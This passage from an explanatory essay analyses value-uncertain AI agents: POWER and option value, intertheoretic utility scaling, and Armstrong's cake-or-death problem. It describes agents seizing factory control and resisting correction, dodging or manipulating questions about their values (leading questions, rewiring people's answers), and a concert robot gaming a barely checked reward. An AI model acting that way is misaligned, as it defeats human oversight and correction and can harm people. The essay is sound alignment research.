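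It therefore makes the clips it can undo, even though it gets ten fewer. If it were never going to see the coin, the switches would be useless and it would choose the ordinary clips, which would be worth 2, compared with 1.8 for the reversible ones. It would also choose the ordinary clips if it were more than about 91% sure of heads, however soon it expected to see the coin. A reversible act is worth a sacrifice only if the agent expects to learn something and there is a reasonable chance that it will want to change course.

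Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, model an assistant that moves from state to state without knowing its true reward function, which a person later reveals. The assistant learns nothing about the reward before then and cannot affect when the reveal comes. The researchers prove that the value of its conduct before the reveal is the average reward it collects while it waits plus a term they call POWER. POWER is how well the assistant could do from the state it has reached if it optimally pursued each reward function it might have, averaged over those functions.

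This covers the cases above. If the reveal is postponed indefinitely, the POWER term vanishes and the assistant can do no better than pursue the average reward, as in the null result. If the average reward is the same everywhere, only POWER matters. If POWER is the same everywhere, as it is when unused presses don't carry over, only the average reward matters. Turner and colleagues give the example of an Uber driver without a passenger, who heads for a spot within easy reach of many likely customers.

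They also show that the problem becomes much easier if the reveal has a fixed probability p at every step. The assistant can then treat each state as having a single known reward, which is (1 − p) times the average reward there plus p times the average of what it could achieve from there once it knew the function. Problems in which an agent must keep track of a hidden fact are computationally very hard in general, but this one reduces to an ordinary planning problem with nothing hidden.

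The paper addresses side effects. In one of its test environments, an agent on its way to a goal square can push a crate into a corner, where the crate will stay permanently. The agent's stated reward does not depend on where the crate is, but its true reward might. Turner and others had earlier penalised agents for changing how well they could pursue a set of randomly chosen goals, and found that this made the agents avoid irreversible changes. The 2022 theorem gives a reason why the penalty should work, at least if the designers' real wishes are among the possibilities the agent is keeping open.

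### Gaining control of the factories

More worryingly, the wish to keep options open can lead an agent to seek control. Suppose the agent is at even odds and can spend today taking over a paperclip factory, which will let it make or destroy 10,000 clips tomorrow, after it has seen the coin. With d = 0.9, taking over the factory is worth 9,000, while using all 100 of its presses today is worth nothing. So an agent that is indifferent about paperclips can still care a great deal about who controls the factory, because control is useful under both candidates, except to the agent with the sealed coin.

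A plain paperclip maximiser would want the factory too. Many different final goals lead an agent to want control and resources. These goals are *instrumental*, meaning that the agent wants them for what they lead to. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) is about this wider tendency, and in it the people trying to predict an agent, rather than the agent itself, don't know which reward function it will pursue. The paper notes that its results on power-seeking also hold if everyone knows the function.

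Uncertainty does affect which resources the agent buys. It may choose a resource that is useful for both candidate functions over one that is best for only one. Suppose the factory can make or destroy 12,000 clips, and a wire mill at the same price can make 20,000 but destroy none. A maximiser that is certain it wants clips buys the mill. The coin-flip agent at even odds buys the factory, because the factory is worth 12,000 either way, while the mill is worth 20,000 if heads and nothing if tails, or 10,000 on average.

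Turner and colleagues warn that an agent maximising its own POWER may be bad for people. It may prevent them from correcting it, or move out of their reach. Neither is a loss to the agent under their theorem, because in their model the agent learns its utility function whatever it does.

### Choosing between menus

How an agent values future options can also help an observer find out what sort of agent it is. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a set of options today and pick one item from it later. A person who knows exactly what they will want should value a set only for its best item, so they would never prefer the merger of two sets to the better of the two. Kreps allowed people to strictly prefer the merged set to either one, and showed when we can describe them as though they were uncertain about their future tastes.

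In a simple case with the buttons, an agent must use all 100 presses tomorrow and decides today which buttons the machine will have. The coin or toss is fair, and the agent discounts nothing. The table shows the value of each machine according to the agent's utility function today.

| Agent | "Make" only | "Destroy" only | Both buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain that it wants clips | 100 | −100 | 100 |
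| Coin-flip agent that will see the coin first | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Coin-flip agent whose coin is sealed away | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wants clips today, but programmers will rewrite it tonight on tails | 100 | −100 | 0 |

The second agent shows Kreps's pattern because it places no value on either button alone but values the pair at 100. The last agent would give something up to have the "destroy" button removed, since it expects a successor that might use it. So two agents that would press the same buttons tomorrow can be distinguished by the machine they choose today.

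*Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extended Kreps's analysis to people who sometimes prefer to commit themselves in this way. It also showed that if a person chooses from a richer collection of menus, the choices determine an essentially unique set of possible future preferences, which they could not do in Kreps's model. An observer could therefore in principle work out an agent's candidate utility functions from its choices between menus. This would not work for the sealed-coin agent, because it makes the same choices as an agent that cares about nothing.

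### Does uncertainty make an agent moderate?

An agent can be unsure of its values and still pursue one possible goal to an extreme, such as turning everything into paperclips. The 51/49 agent makes as many paperclips as a plain maximiser does, because of a difference in probability of only two percentage points.

The agent does hedge if the candidate functions have diminishing returns. Suppose it has metal for 100 items. Its utility function is either the square root of the number of clips, with probability 0.8, or the square root of the number of staples, with probability 0.2. Its best plan is to make about 94 clips and 6 staples. But an agent certain that it valued both, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, would make the same mixture. The mixture comes from the shape of the average function, and the agent's uncertainty only supplies the weights.

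Changing the agent's objective can also produce hedging. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers several equally likely reward functions, each of which gives 1 for a different action and 0 for the rest. The policy draws n actions at random, and the objective counts a success if at least one of them is the rewarded action. When n is 2 or more, the only optimal policy gives every candidate action the same probability. With two candidate actions and two draws, an even split succeeds 75% of the time, while always picking the same action succeeds 50%. With a single draw, every way of dividing the probability between the candidate actions does equally well.

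The same objective can make the 51/49 split optimal. If the agent gets two independent tries and only the better one counts, the best policy is to choose "make" with a probability of exactly 0.51. Real button presses don't work like that, because a wrong press destroys a clip that the agent wanted.

An agent that expects to learn its utility function is cautious in that it waits and avoids actions it cannot undo. But control of the factory is also most attractive to it, compared with using the buttons, while it still expects to learn. Its caution lasts only until it sees the coin, after which it makes or destroys as many clips as it can.

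Lasting restraint most plausibly comes from a candidate that scores some act as very bad. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that each clip is worth 1, but gives 5% probability to a candidate that scores each clip at −30. Then a clip is worth 0.95 − 1.5 = −0.55, and the agent leaves the machine alone. This is roughly how Bostrom hoped the sealed envelope would discourage harm. If the second candidate scored each clip at −10 instead, a clip would be worth 0.45 and the agent would keep pressing "make".

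The agent's behaviour can therefore depend on the size of the numbers as much as on the probabilities, and the numbers are partly a matter of convention. Boutilier (2003) raised this problem for software that makes decisions for a user whose utility function it does not know. The natural method is to calculate a decision's expected utility under each possible function and then average the results, which he calls "expected expected utility". He points out that the resulting decisions are sensitive to exactly how the functions are written down. Replacing −u with −2u does not change the preferences it represents, because both functions rank all acts in the same order. But it changes the 51/49 agent's average from 0.02u to 0.51u − 0.98u = −0.47u, so the agent destroys paperclips instead of making them.

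## How the candidates are put on a common scale

Doubling one of its candidate functions made the 51/49 agent switch from making paperclips to destroying them. This cannot happen to an agent that is certain of its utility function. If we replace u with ku + c, where k is any positive number and c is any number, the expected utility of each act changes from EU(a) to k × EU(a) + c, so the best act stays the same. Similarly, converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which one is highest. According to *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, a paper on moral uncertainty, such a change preserves the order of the outcomes and ratios of differences, such as "the step from A to B is twice the step from B to C", but not claims such as "A is worth 10" or "A is worth twice as much as B".

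An uncertain agent is different because it adds its candidate functions together, weighted by probability. Suppose a coin flip settles whether clips or staples matter, and the agent has enough wire for one item. If the coin landed heads, a clip is worth 1 and a staple 0; if it landed tails, these values are reversed. At even odds each item has an expected utility of 0.5, so the agent is indifferent. Multiplying the staple function by ten raises the staple's expected utility to 5 and leaves the clip's at 0.5, so the agent makes a staple. It would make a clip instead only if it were more than 10/11 (about 91%) sure of heads.

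### Added constants

Constants are usually harmless even to an uncertain agent. If we add a constant cθ to the candidate selected by θ, then

EU(a) = Σ P(θ) × EUθ(a) + Σ P(θ) × cθ

where EUθ(a) is the expected utility of act a according to that candidate. The second sum is the same for every act, so it cannot affect the choice. *An attempt at preference uncertainty using VNM*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses this argument to set all the constants to zero. It also states the assumption behind the argument, which is that actions cannot change what is right.

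If the agent can affect the coin, P(θ) becomes P(θ | a) and the second sum depends on the act. Suppose 50 is added to the score of every tails world, and the agent has a lever that sets the coin to tails. Pulling it raises the probability of tails from 0.5 to 1, which adds 25 to the expected score before the agent has made anything. The agent would give up its wire to pull the lever, although the value of clips and staples under each candidate is unchanged. An agent that follows evidential decision theory would also favour an act that was evidence of tails but did not cause it.

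### Probability and scale look the same from outside

Suppose one agent thinks heads and tails are equally likely, but its staple function has twice the scale of its clip function, so a staple is worth 2 in tails worlds. A second agent has both functions on the same scale and thinks the probability of tails is 2/3. The first agent assigns a clip an expected value of 1/2 and a staple 1. The second assigns them 1/3 and 2/3. Both treat a staple as worth two clips, so they always make the same choice.

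Giving the two agents evidence does not help to tell them apart. If a witness who is right four times out of five reports heads, the even-odds agent's probability of tails falls to 0.2, so a clip is worth 0.8 to it and a staple 0.4. The two-thirds agent's probability of tails falls to 1/3, so a clip is worth 2/3 to it and a staple 1/3. Both agents now value one clip as much as two staples. They still agree because choices depend only on the ratio between the candidates' products of probability and scale, and the report of heads divides the ratio of the staple function's product to the clip function's by four for both agents.

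Bets on the coin, with cake as the prize, can distinguish the two agents only if the observer knows that cake is worth the same to each agent however the coin landed. If it is, the even-odds agent will value bets on heads and tails equally, while the two-thirds agent will value a bet on tails twice as much as a bet on heads. But an agent that gives tails a probability of 2/3 and values cake twice as much in heads worlds would bet just as the even-odds agent does.

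Economists call a utility function *state-dependent* if the value of a prize depends on the state of the world in which the agent receives it. For example, money may have a different value to someone when they are ill. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory derives a person's probabilities from their choices on the assumption that each prize has the same value in every state. Without that assumption, many combinations of probabilities and utilities fit the same choices. A meta-utility function is state-dependent by design, because it makes a clip's value depend on the coin.

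The combinations may still differ in other ways. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* argues that representations can determine the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. With an artificial agent, we might be able to look inside and see which representation it uses. If one program stores 0.5 as the probability of tails and another stores 0.67, only the first is right about a fair coin, even if the two always act alike.

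### Who sets the exchange rate?

For the coin-flip agent, the scale is part of the specification. Whoever writes U must assign one number to "one clip, heads" and another to "one staple, tails", and these numbers fix the exchange rate. If they are 1 and 10, there is no further fact for the agent to discover about whether a staple is really worth ten clips.

*An attempt at preference uncertainty using VNM* takes a similar view of people. Its example is someone choosing between a hamburger and a salad who is unsure whether eating meat is wrong. Suppose the burger is better than the salad by 1 if eating meat is harmless and worse by k if eating meat is wrong. Someone who is indifferent between them when the probability that eating meat is wrong is 10% has a k of 9, because 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 × 9. The post concludes that exchange rates like k are free parameters, which people should set to match their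 preferences. A commenter called this "kind of a cop-out" because it does not help someone who has several moral theories and no idea how their scales compare.

Another commenter showed that averaging over the possible exchange rates doesn't solve the problem. Suppose it is equally likely that a staple is worth two clips and that a clip is worth two staples. Then a staple is worth either 2 or 0.5 clips, which averages 1.25, and by the same calculation a clip is worth 1.25 staples on average, so each is worth more than the other. To get a consistent answer, we need a unit that stays the same across both possibilities, and the original problem was that we had no such unit.

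### Doubts about comparing moral theories

In *Does MITE Make Right?*, the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that moral theories do not supply a common scale. An axiology, or theory of what is valuable, generally gives only a preference ordering, which determines a value function only up to scale and an added constant. His main example is someone unsure whether to rank worlds by total or by average happiness. A policy would raise the population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness, from x to x/2. The total would rise by 6 billion x and the average would fall by x/2. If these figures are compared directly, the agent should adopt the policy as long as the total view has a probability above about one in 12 billion, which Hedden thinks is crazy. Multiplying the average view's values by some large number would only change this threshold, and neither theory determines what the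 threshold should be.

One of the proposals Hedden rejects is to match the scales of two views where the views agree. The total view and the average view agree about worlds with one person, so we could give them the same values there. But they also agree about the ratios between value differences in worlds with two equally happy people. If we match the scales on one-person worlds, the total view gives each of these two-person worlds twice the value that the average view does. If we match them on the two-person worlds instead, the views give one-person worlds different values.

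A more mechanical approach, *normalisation*, rescales each function so that they all share some feature, such as the distance between the best and worst options. Ted Lockhart proposed doing this separately for every choice, so that all candidates have the same amount at stake. Suppose the agent could use its wire to make either one clip or a thousand staples, and thinks it equally likely that its function values clips or staples. Lockhart's rule would then count the two options as equally good.

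MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, give a good reason to reject rules of this kind. Suppose one utilitarian theory counts only humans, and a second also counts animals, at half the value of humans. A world with 100 humans and 800 animals scores 100 on the first theory and 500 on the second. Making the ranges equal divides the second theory's values by five, so the 100 humans are worth 20 on it instead of 100. Someone who comes to believe that animals matter too would then have to believe that humans matter a fifth as much as they used to think.

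Normalisation can also leave an agent worse off by every candidate's standard. Gustafsson argues this in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* for several rules that avoid comparing theories, including one that equalises their variance. It might also happen under Lockhart's rule. Suppose an agent that is 51% sure that clips matter is offered one clip for ten staples. The rule treats both candidates as having the same amount at stake, so the agent follows the likelier one and accepts. New evidence then makes it 51% sure that staples matter, and it gives ten clips for one staple, leaving it with nine fewer of each than it started with. With both functions on a fixed one-to-one scale, it would have refused both trades.

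### A scale shared by all theories

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think the exchange rate between two moral theories can be a matter of fact. They begin with pairs of theories that agree about everything except how much is at stake. In their example, Sophie believes that everyone's welfare matters, but that her relationships give extra value to the welfare of her friends and family. She then comes to think that everyone counts equally. She might conclude that relationships add nothing, so her friends and family matter less than she thought, or that she should regard everyone as family, so strangers matter more. Both views rank all acts in the same way, but it seems fitting for her to feel disappointment at the first and wonder at the second.

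MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord use an analogy with mass to explain how there can be a universal scale of *choiceworthiness*, their term for the strength of the reasons for choosing an option. If each object has its own intrinsic amount of mass, there could be a world just like ours except that everything was twice as massive. This would be impossible if mass consisted only of relations between objects, since all the relations would be the same. They treat choiceworthiness as intrinsic too, so its degrees are the same properties whichever theory is true, and this provides the universal scale.

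This does not tell us where on the scale a theory belongs. They address this by treating every rescaled version of a theory as a separate theory and dividing belief among the versions, as one does in the rest of ethics. A version on which a year of healthy life is worth a million times what other theories say should get very little belief. This avoids the trouble with averaging clips and staples, because every possibility is already stated in the same unit. But they acknowledge that it relies on moral realism, the view that there are moral facts. Someone who invents a goal about paperclips has no such facts and has to choose the scale.

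### One function, "whichever it is"

Jennifer Carr tries to do without comparisons between theories. In her 2020 paper "Normative Uncertainty without Theories", the agent has probabilities for how valuable each option really is, rather than for which theory is true. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* gives the rule as

EU(a) = Σ P(u(a) = λ) × λ, summing over every possible value λ

where u means "the genuine moral choiceworthiness function, whatever it is". It is specified *de dicto*, by a description, so the agent can use it without knowing which function fits. There is only one function in the formula, so there seem to be no scales to reconcile.

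In *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, Aboodi (2022) replies that the difficulty returns when the agent has to set its probabilities. He imagines a man who is wondering whether to eat fish and finds two functions to maximise, one on Peter Singer's blog and one in an old manuscript by the philosopher W. D. Ross. The man can call them rival guesses about the one true function, but he has no reason to think they use the same unit.

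Aboodi then describes a case where the method works, in which a woman has conflicting intuitions about eating fish. She first supposes that animal suffering is negligible, and gives eating the fish a value of 1 and avoiding it −1. Keeping the same unit, she then supposes that animal suffering counts as much as human suffering. Avoiding the fish is still −1, but eating it is now −6. If she considers the two hypotheses equally likely, eating has an expected value of −2.5 and avoiding −1, so she doesn't eat the fish. She can compare the hypotheses because she assigned values under both in the same unit.

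A designer who writes out all of an agent's candidate utility functions can do the same. Bostrom's envelope agent has a harder job because it has to come up with its own candidates for what the note says. If it gets one from a charity's annual report and another from a company's accounts, it has the same problem as the man with the blog and the manuscript.

### How much would you want it, supposing the theory were true?

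Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, a paper in the journal *Ergo*, blames the problem on asking how much value a theory assigns to an option. Makins would ask how much the agent desires the option, supposing the theory is true. The rule is then

ED(a) = Σ P(T) × d(a | T), summing over every theory T

where d(a | T) is how strongly the agent desires a on that supposition. All these numbers measure the same thing, the strength of one agent's desires, so they need no conversion.

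The philosopher Richard Bradley objects that a supposition is a standpoint from which we evaluate things, and that we cannot compare evaluations made from different standpoints. Makins replies that we routinely make such comparisons. Bradley's own example is someone who would like to go to the beach if it is sunny but not if it is rainy.

This approach can also handle theories without numbers. The Ten Commandments forbid lying but assign it no value, yet a person can say how much they would want to tell a friend a painful truth if the Commandments were correct. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* handles such theories by giving each option a range of values. It also questions whether any credible theory is wholly without quantities. A theory that only ranked options could place giving $4,999 to charity below giving $5,000, and bombing a school lower still, but it couldn't represent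 the bombing as *a lot* worse.

The coin-flip agent's U already has the form that Makins recommends, since it assigns a value to a clip supposing heads and to a staple supposing tails. A person may find these values by reflecting on what they want. A new artificial agent has no desires to reflect on until someone gives it some, so its designers still have to choose the exchange rate between clips and staples.

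### Swamping

Once the candidates share a scale, one with very high stakes can outweigh all the others. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that only clips matter, each worth 1, and gives a 1% chance to only staples mattering, each worth 1,000. A clip then has an expected utility of 0.99 and a staple 10, so the agent makes staples even though it is almost sure they are worthless. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord accept that their view has this result. On their view, someone unsure whether future people matter as well as present people should weigh some 7 billion people against an expected future population of at least tens of trillions. Even a small probability that future people matter will then determine almost any decision that affects the long-term future.

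They reply that nobody would accept the same complaint about a factual hypothesis. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Until someone had done the calculations, that hypothesis would have dominated any estimate of the test's expected value, but this was no reason to think that destroying the planet would be less bad. They think that tiny probabilities of enormous stakes are a problem for decision theory in general, and that whatever solves it will probably work for moral uncertainty too.

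Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, doubts that the solutions will carry over. One solution is to cap utility, but on some moral theories each additional happy person adds as much value as the one before, without limit. Someone who is really uncertain about morality cannot rule out all such theories, and one is enough to bring the problem back. Baker also argues that normalisation prevents swamping only by making the agent insensitive to how much is at stake, when sensitivity to the stakes was the main attraction of weighing theories by expected value.

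An agent that has to think of its own candidates is especially likely to let improbable candidates with large scales dominate its decisions. Suppose each new candidate is half as probable as the last but has three times the scale. Each then contributes 1.5 times as much to the agent's expected utility as the one before, so the least probable candidates have the most influence, and the total grows without limit as the agent adds more.

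Makins's rule partly avoids this problem, because a person's desires need not be as strong as a theory implies they should be. In his example, a lottery winner gives a probability of 0.4 to a theory on which a donation to a malaria charity is worth 1,000 and a gift to their family is worth 10. They give the other 0.6 to a theory on which the donation is worth 40 and the gift 60. With these numbers, the donation wins by 424 to 40. But suppose the winner would want the donation only three times as much as the gift even if they were convinced of the first theory. Replacing 1,000 with 30 lowers the donation's score to 36, below the gift's 40, so the winner gives the money to their family. Makins concedes that one theory can still dominate the choices of people with extreme enough desires, but he doesn't see why their choices shouldn't reflect those desires.

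Because the designer writes U, they have more freedom than Baker's uncertain person and can cap every candidate. But capping changes the preferences that the candidates represent. If the staple function stops rising at a million staples, an agent that has made a million and then learns that the coin landed tails has no reason to make another.

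## The cake-or-death problem: agents that avoid or seek answers about their values

By Good's theorem, an agent never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before it chooses. Yet some value learners avoid free answers about their values, and others would make great efforts to get them. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explained this with an example named after an Eddie Izzard comedy sketch. An agent can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It has two candidate utility functions, which it considers equally likely to be correct. One gives 1 for each cake and nothing for deaths, and the other gives 1 for each death and nothing for cakes. Before it acts, the agent can ask its programmer whether cakes or deaths are better. Asking is free, and the answer will remove all doubt.

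### Judging tomorrow's acts by today's values

In the naive version, the correctness probability is P(C(u) | e, a), which does not depend on the world. The agent therefore counts a cake as worth 0.5 and each death as worth 0.5, whatever it may hear later. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, worth 1.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to end up baking a cake or causing three deaths, so

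asking = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1

not asking = 1.5

The agent doesn't ask, and it would give up anything worth less than 0.5 to avoid hearing the answer. *Cake, or death!* explains that the agent will value the cake at 1 once the programmer has said "cake", but for now it values it at only 0.5.

Like the agent whose programmers may rewrite it tonight, this agent judges its successor's actions by its own current values, so Good's theorem doesn't apply to it. Armstrong warns that designers can easily build such an agent without realising it.

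The solution is to make correctness depend on the world, as in the meta-utility function. There are three kinds of world here: the agent asks and hears "cake", it asks and hears "death", or it doesn't ask. In the first kind, only cake is good, and in the second, only death is. In the third, each candidate still has a correctness probability of 0.5. The agent now scores a cake at 1 in worlds where it hears "cake", even before it has asked, so

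asking = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

not asking = 1.5

and it asks.

### Foreseeing the answer

In the sophisticated version, the agent has worked out from earlier observations that the programmer would say "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it will be in the third kind of world, where each candidate utility function still has a 0.5 probability of being correct and three deaths are worth 1.5. So it doesn't ask, and it causes the three deaths. Armstrong compares this to plausible deniability.

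If cakes were easier to produce than deaths, the agent would be too eager to ask. Suppose it could make three cakes or cause one death, and again expects to hear "cake". Asking then has an expected utility of 3 and not asking 1.5, so the agent would sacrifice up to 1.5 to get the answer. Armstrong points out that this sacrifice could be very painful for people.

An agent that isn't sure of the answer can try to influence it by choosing whom to ask, waiting until they are tired, or asking leading questions. Armstrong also mentions trolley problems, in which people tend to react differently to diverting a train so that it kills one person than to pushing someone in front of it, although the two cases are formally similar. An agent that learned values by generalising from examples could present whichever case got the reaction it wanted.

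This agent reasons correctly given its utility function, which is fixed and assigns 1.5 to causing three deaths without asking, whatever the programmer would have said. In the discussion below Armstrong's *Proper value learning through indifference* (2014), he compares such an agent to a child who doesn't ask whether eating cookies is bad. If the child scores leaving the cookie at 0, eating it without asking at 1, and eating it after a refusal at −1, then a child who expects a refusal does best by eating it without asking. The designers wanted the answer to reveal whether cake was good, but they mistakenly wrote a function in which hearing the answer makes cake good.

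### Conservation of expected ethics

Armstrong's remedy is to restrict the correctness probabilities. For every candidate u and every act a, he requires

E(P(C(u) | a)) = P(C(u))

In words, no act can change the average of the probabilities the agent might end up giving to u. He calls this *conservation of expected ethics*. We can call this form plain conservation, to distinguish it from the stronger form that the mixed version of the problem needs.

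The model for this is a theorem of probability, which AI Alignment Forum's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* describes as a balance between the evidence one expects and the counter-evidence. When the coin-flip agent is 90% sure of heads, the witness's report has a 74% chance of raising the agent's confidence to about 97% and a 26% chance of lowering it to about 69%. The average is still 90%, because the likely small rise balances the unlikely large fall.

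Plain conservation allows an agent to learn. If the agent cannot predict the programmer's answer, asking will move the probability that cake is good from 0.5 to either 0 or 1, with equal chance, so the expected probability stays at 0.5. If it foresees the answer "cake", asking would certainly move the probability to 1, so plain conservation requires the probability to be 1 already. Three deaths are then worth nothing to the agent even if it doesn't ask, so it bakes a cake either way and has no reason to avoid the question.

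Armstrong then found a mixed version that plain conservation does not prevent. Suppose that the agent can make three of whichever product is easy or one of whichever is hard. It doesn't yet know which is which, but it will find out before it has to choose. If it learns nothing about values, it will make three of the easy product, for an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. But it knows that if it asks, a reliable source will say that the hard product is the morally valuable one. It would then make one of the hard product, worth 1, so it prefers not to ask. If it expected to hear that the easy product was the morally valuable one, asking would be worth 3 and it would strongly prefer to ask.

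The source's statement doesn't favour cake over death, so the probability that cake is good stays at 0.5 and plain conservation is satisfied. But the statement does change the probability that cake is good *given that cake is easy*, which falls from 0.5 to 0. Armstrong therefore requires the same balance given any fact h:

E(P(C(u) | h, a)) = P(C(u) | h)

We can call this conditional conservation. If the agent knows that asking would set the probability that death is good, given that death is easy, to zero, then that probability must already be zero. The agent will then make one unit of the hard product whether or not it asks, so it gains nothing by avoiding the question. Plain conservation is the special case in which the condition h is trivially true.

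The table gives the values of asking and not asking when the agent's probabilities that each utility function is correct depend on the world. Plain and conditional conservation are further requirements on those probabilities.

| What the agent expects to hear | No further requirement | Plain conservation | Conditional conservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cake" or "death", with equal probability | 2 and 1.5 | 2 and 1.5 | 2 and 1.5 |
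| "Cake" | 1 and 1.5 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| "The moral value is the hard one" | 1 and 1.5 | 1 and 1.5 | 1 and 1 |

Neither requirement is enough to solve the naive version. The naive agent also expects its probability for cake to average 0.5 after asking, but it refuses to ask because it judges its later actions by its present values.

An agent that meets all the requirements seeks information about its values only to make better decisions. Designers might want a new agent to be more curious than that, but an extra reward for learning its values could have side effects. Armstrong notes that the agent might then avoid anyone likely to contradict the people it had already consulted, because hearing the contradiction would make it unlearn some of its values.

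Armstrong didn't know how to build an agent that satisfied conditional conservation. One idea was to choose starting probabilities and then normalise them until the equations held, but he was unsure whether this would work in general. He also thought the requirement might be too strong to be useful and might have to apply to fewer facts.

### Reflection about beliefs and desires

Armstrong compares his requirement to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's *reflection principle*. Briggs's *Distorted Reflection* gives the principle, roughly, as the rule that a person's credence in a claim should equal their expected future credence in it. Someone who knows they will later be 90% sure that it will rain should be 90% sure now. Similarly, an agent that knows what its values will be should already have those values.

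The reflection principle has well-known exceptions. Critics mainly gave examples like Ulysses, who in van Fraassen's (1995) description foresaw that he would not be thinking properly when he heard the sirens. The blog post *Desire Reflection* gives the example of someone who knows that a blow to the head will make them believe tomorrow that the Earth is flat. They should not believe it today. But if they know that surprising new evidence will rationally convince them, they should already think the Earth is probably flat.

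Likewise, an agent that expects hackers to make it value deaths should not start valuing deaths now. So conserving expected ethics is desirable only if the designers have made sure that whatever changes the agent's values is good evidence about those values.

Philosophers have a closer equivalent for desires. In *No Regrets, or: Edith Piaf Revamps Decision Theory*, Arntzenius (2007) defines Desire Reflection as the requirement that a person should find something as desirable now as they expect to find it later. Suppose someone has a standing order for orange juice. Today they would pay ten cents to have coffee the day after tomorrow instead, but they know tomorrow they would pay ten cents to switch back. A merchant could take twenty cents from them and leave the order as it was.

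Arntzenius relies on a weaker principle, that merely updating on evidence should not cause such a mismatch. He argues for it by imagining a friend who shares your utilities and initial beliefs but has since learned more, and who can give you advice but not the information. You should surely take the advice, and your better-informed future self is such a friend. An agent that refuses to ask about cake is ignoring the advice its better-informed self would give. Ryan Carey, commenting on a later post by Armstrong, wrote that conservation of expected ethics is roughly the same as Arntzenius's weaker principle.

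*Desire Reflection* objects to Arntzenius's version of the principle. In its example, Mary can buy a lottery ticket for $1, with a 50% chance of winning $1,000. If she doesn't buy one, an administrative error still gives her a 0.01% chance of winning. She should buy the ticket. Later she learns whether she won, but has forgotten whether she bought a ticket. Whether she won or lost, she will hope she didn't buy one, because she would be a dollar richer. So a rational person can do something knowing that they will later hope they didn't.

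Mary's case is odd because her chance of winning depends on whether she buys a ticket. In the sophisticated version of cake or death, the probability that cake is good also depends on what the agent does.

Arntzenius notes that when a person learns something, the average of their possible new conditional probabilities need not equal the old conditional probability. This affects how we should read conditional conservation. Suppose a source will say whether cake is both good and easy. If the two are independent and each has a probability of 0.5, "yes" has a probability of 0.25. The probability that cake is good, given that it is easy, will rise from 0.5 to 1 if the source says "yes" and fall to 0 if it says "no". Weighted by 0.25 and 0.75, these average 0.25 instead of 0.5. But if we suppose that cake is easy, "yes" and "no" are equally likely and the average is 0.5. So the expectation in Armstrong's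 equation has to suppose that h is true, because otherwise ordinary learning would violate the equation.

### What the programmer would have said

One reader of *Cake, or death!* did not see how the sophisticated version could arise, since an agent that has worked out that the programmer will say "cake" seems to have enough evidence that it is in a cake world. The answer was that an agent that doesn't ask is in a third world, separate from the "cake" and "death" worlds. The reader replied that they thought of a world as specifying what would happen under each strategy the agent might choose. Under that definition, the problem seems to go away.

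Decision theorists often use *states* for this purpose. An act and a state together specify an outcome, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains. In cake or death, one state could be that the programmer would say "cake" to anyone who asked, and another that they would say "death". Cake is good in the first state and death in the second, whether or not the agent asks. An agent that foresees the answer "cake" already knows it is in the first state. Three deaths are therefore worth nothing to it, and asking and not asking are both worth 1.

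This also solves the mixed version. If the source would say that the moral value is the hard one, the agent can already rule out every state in which the easy product is good, so hearing the answer from the source gives it no new information.

We can get the same result with complete worlds if the selecting fact is what the programmer would have said rather than what they did say. This splits the third kind of world into two, one where cake is good and one where death is good.

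People may give different answers depending on how the agent asks. Suppose the programmer would say "cake" to a plain question and "death" to a leading one. The designers then have to decide which answer counts. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, suggest using the answer the programmer would give if the agent followed a fixed default policy.

Their example is a robot whose job at a concert is to give wristbands to adults at the door and later serve alcohol at the bar. It earns one point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. It loses a point if it assigns a wristband wrongly and a human catches the error, but humans check only 1% of customers. Suppose the robot thinks there is a two-thirds chance that a young-looking customer is underage. If it gives them a wristband, it has less than a 1% chance of losing a point and will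 almost certainly gain one at the bar, so it gives wristbands to everyone.

Armstrong and O'Rourke change the condition for the reward from "the customer has a wristband" to "the customer would have a wristband if the robot always checked ID". The robot can no longer make this true by handing out wristbands, and it serves only the people it believes are adults, without having to check everyone's ID. But because the reward depends on a hypothetical, people no longer control the robot through what really happens.

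If the designers let correctness depend on what people actually say, the agent can corrupt the answer without making either candidate more likely on average. Armstrong (2016), in *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough*, imagines one robot that rewires people to answer at random, and another that predicts what people will say and rewires them to say the opposite. If the agent is at even odds on the original answer, it is also at even odds on the rewired one, so neither robot violates plain conservation. When whatever people end up saying counts as correct, a scrambled answer is worth 2 to the agent, the same as an honest one, so the agent would scramble the answer for any small benefit.

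Conditional conservation could rule out both robots if h can be a fact such as "left alone, people would have said cake". Given that fact, the probability that cake is good is 1 if a robot asks normally, 0.5 if it rewires people at random, and 0 if it rewires them to say the opposite. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) explores this gap between unriggable and uninfluenceable learning, which the next section covers.

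### Paying an agent to change its values

Specifying what people would have said without interference may be too hard. A commenter on *Proper value learning through indifference* argues that designers of an early AI would find it much easier to point to an input field that the programmers control. The AI could affect that field, so the designers would need to remove its reasons for doing so.

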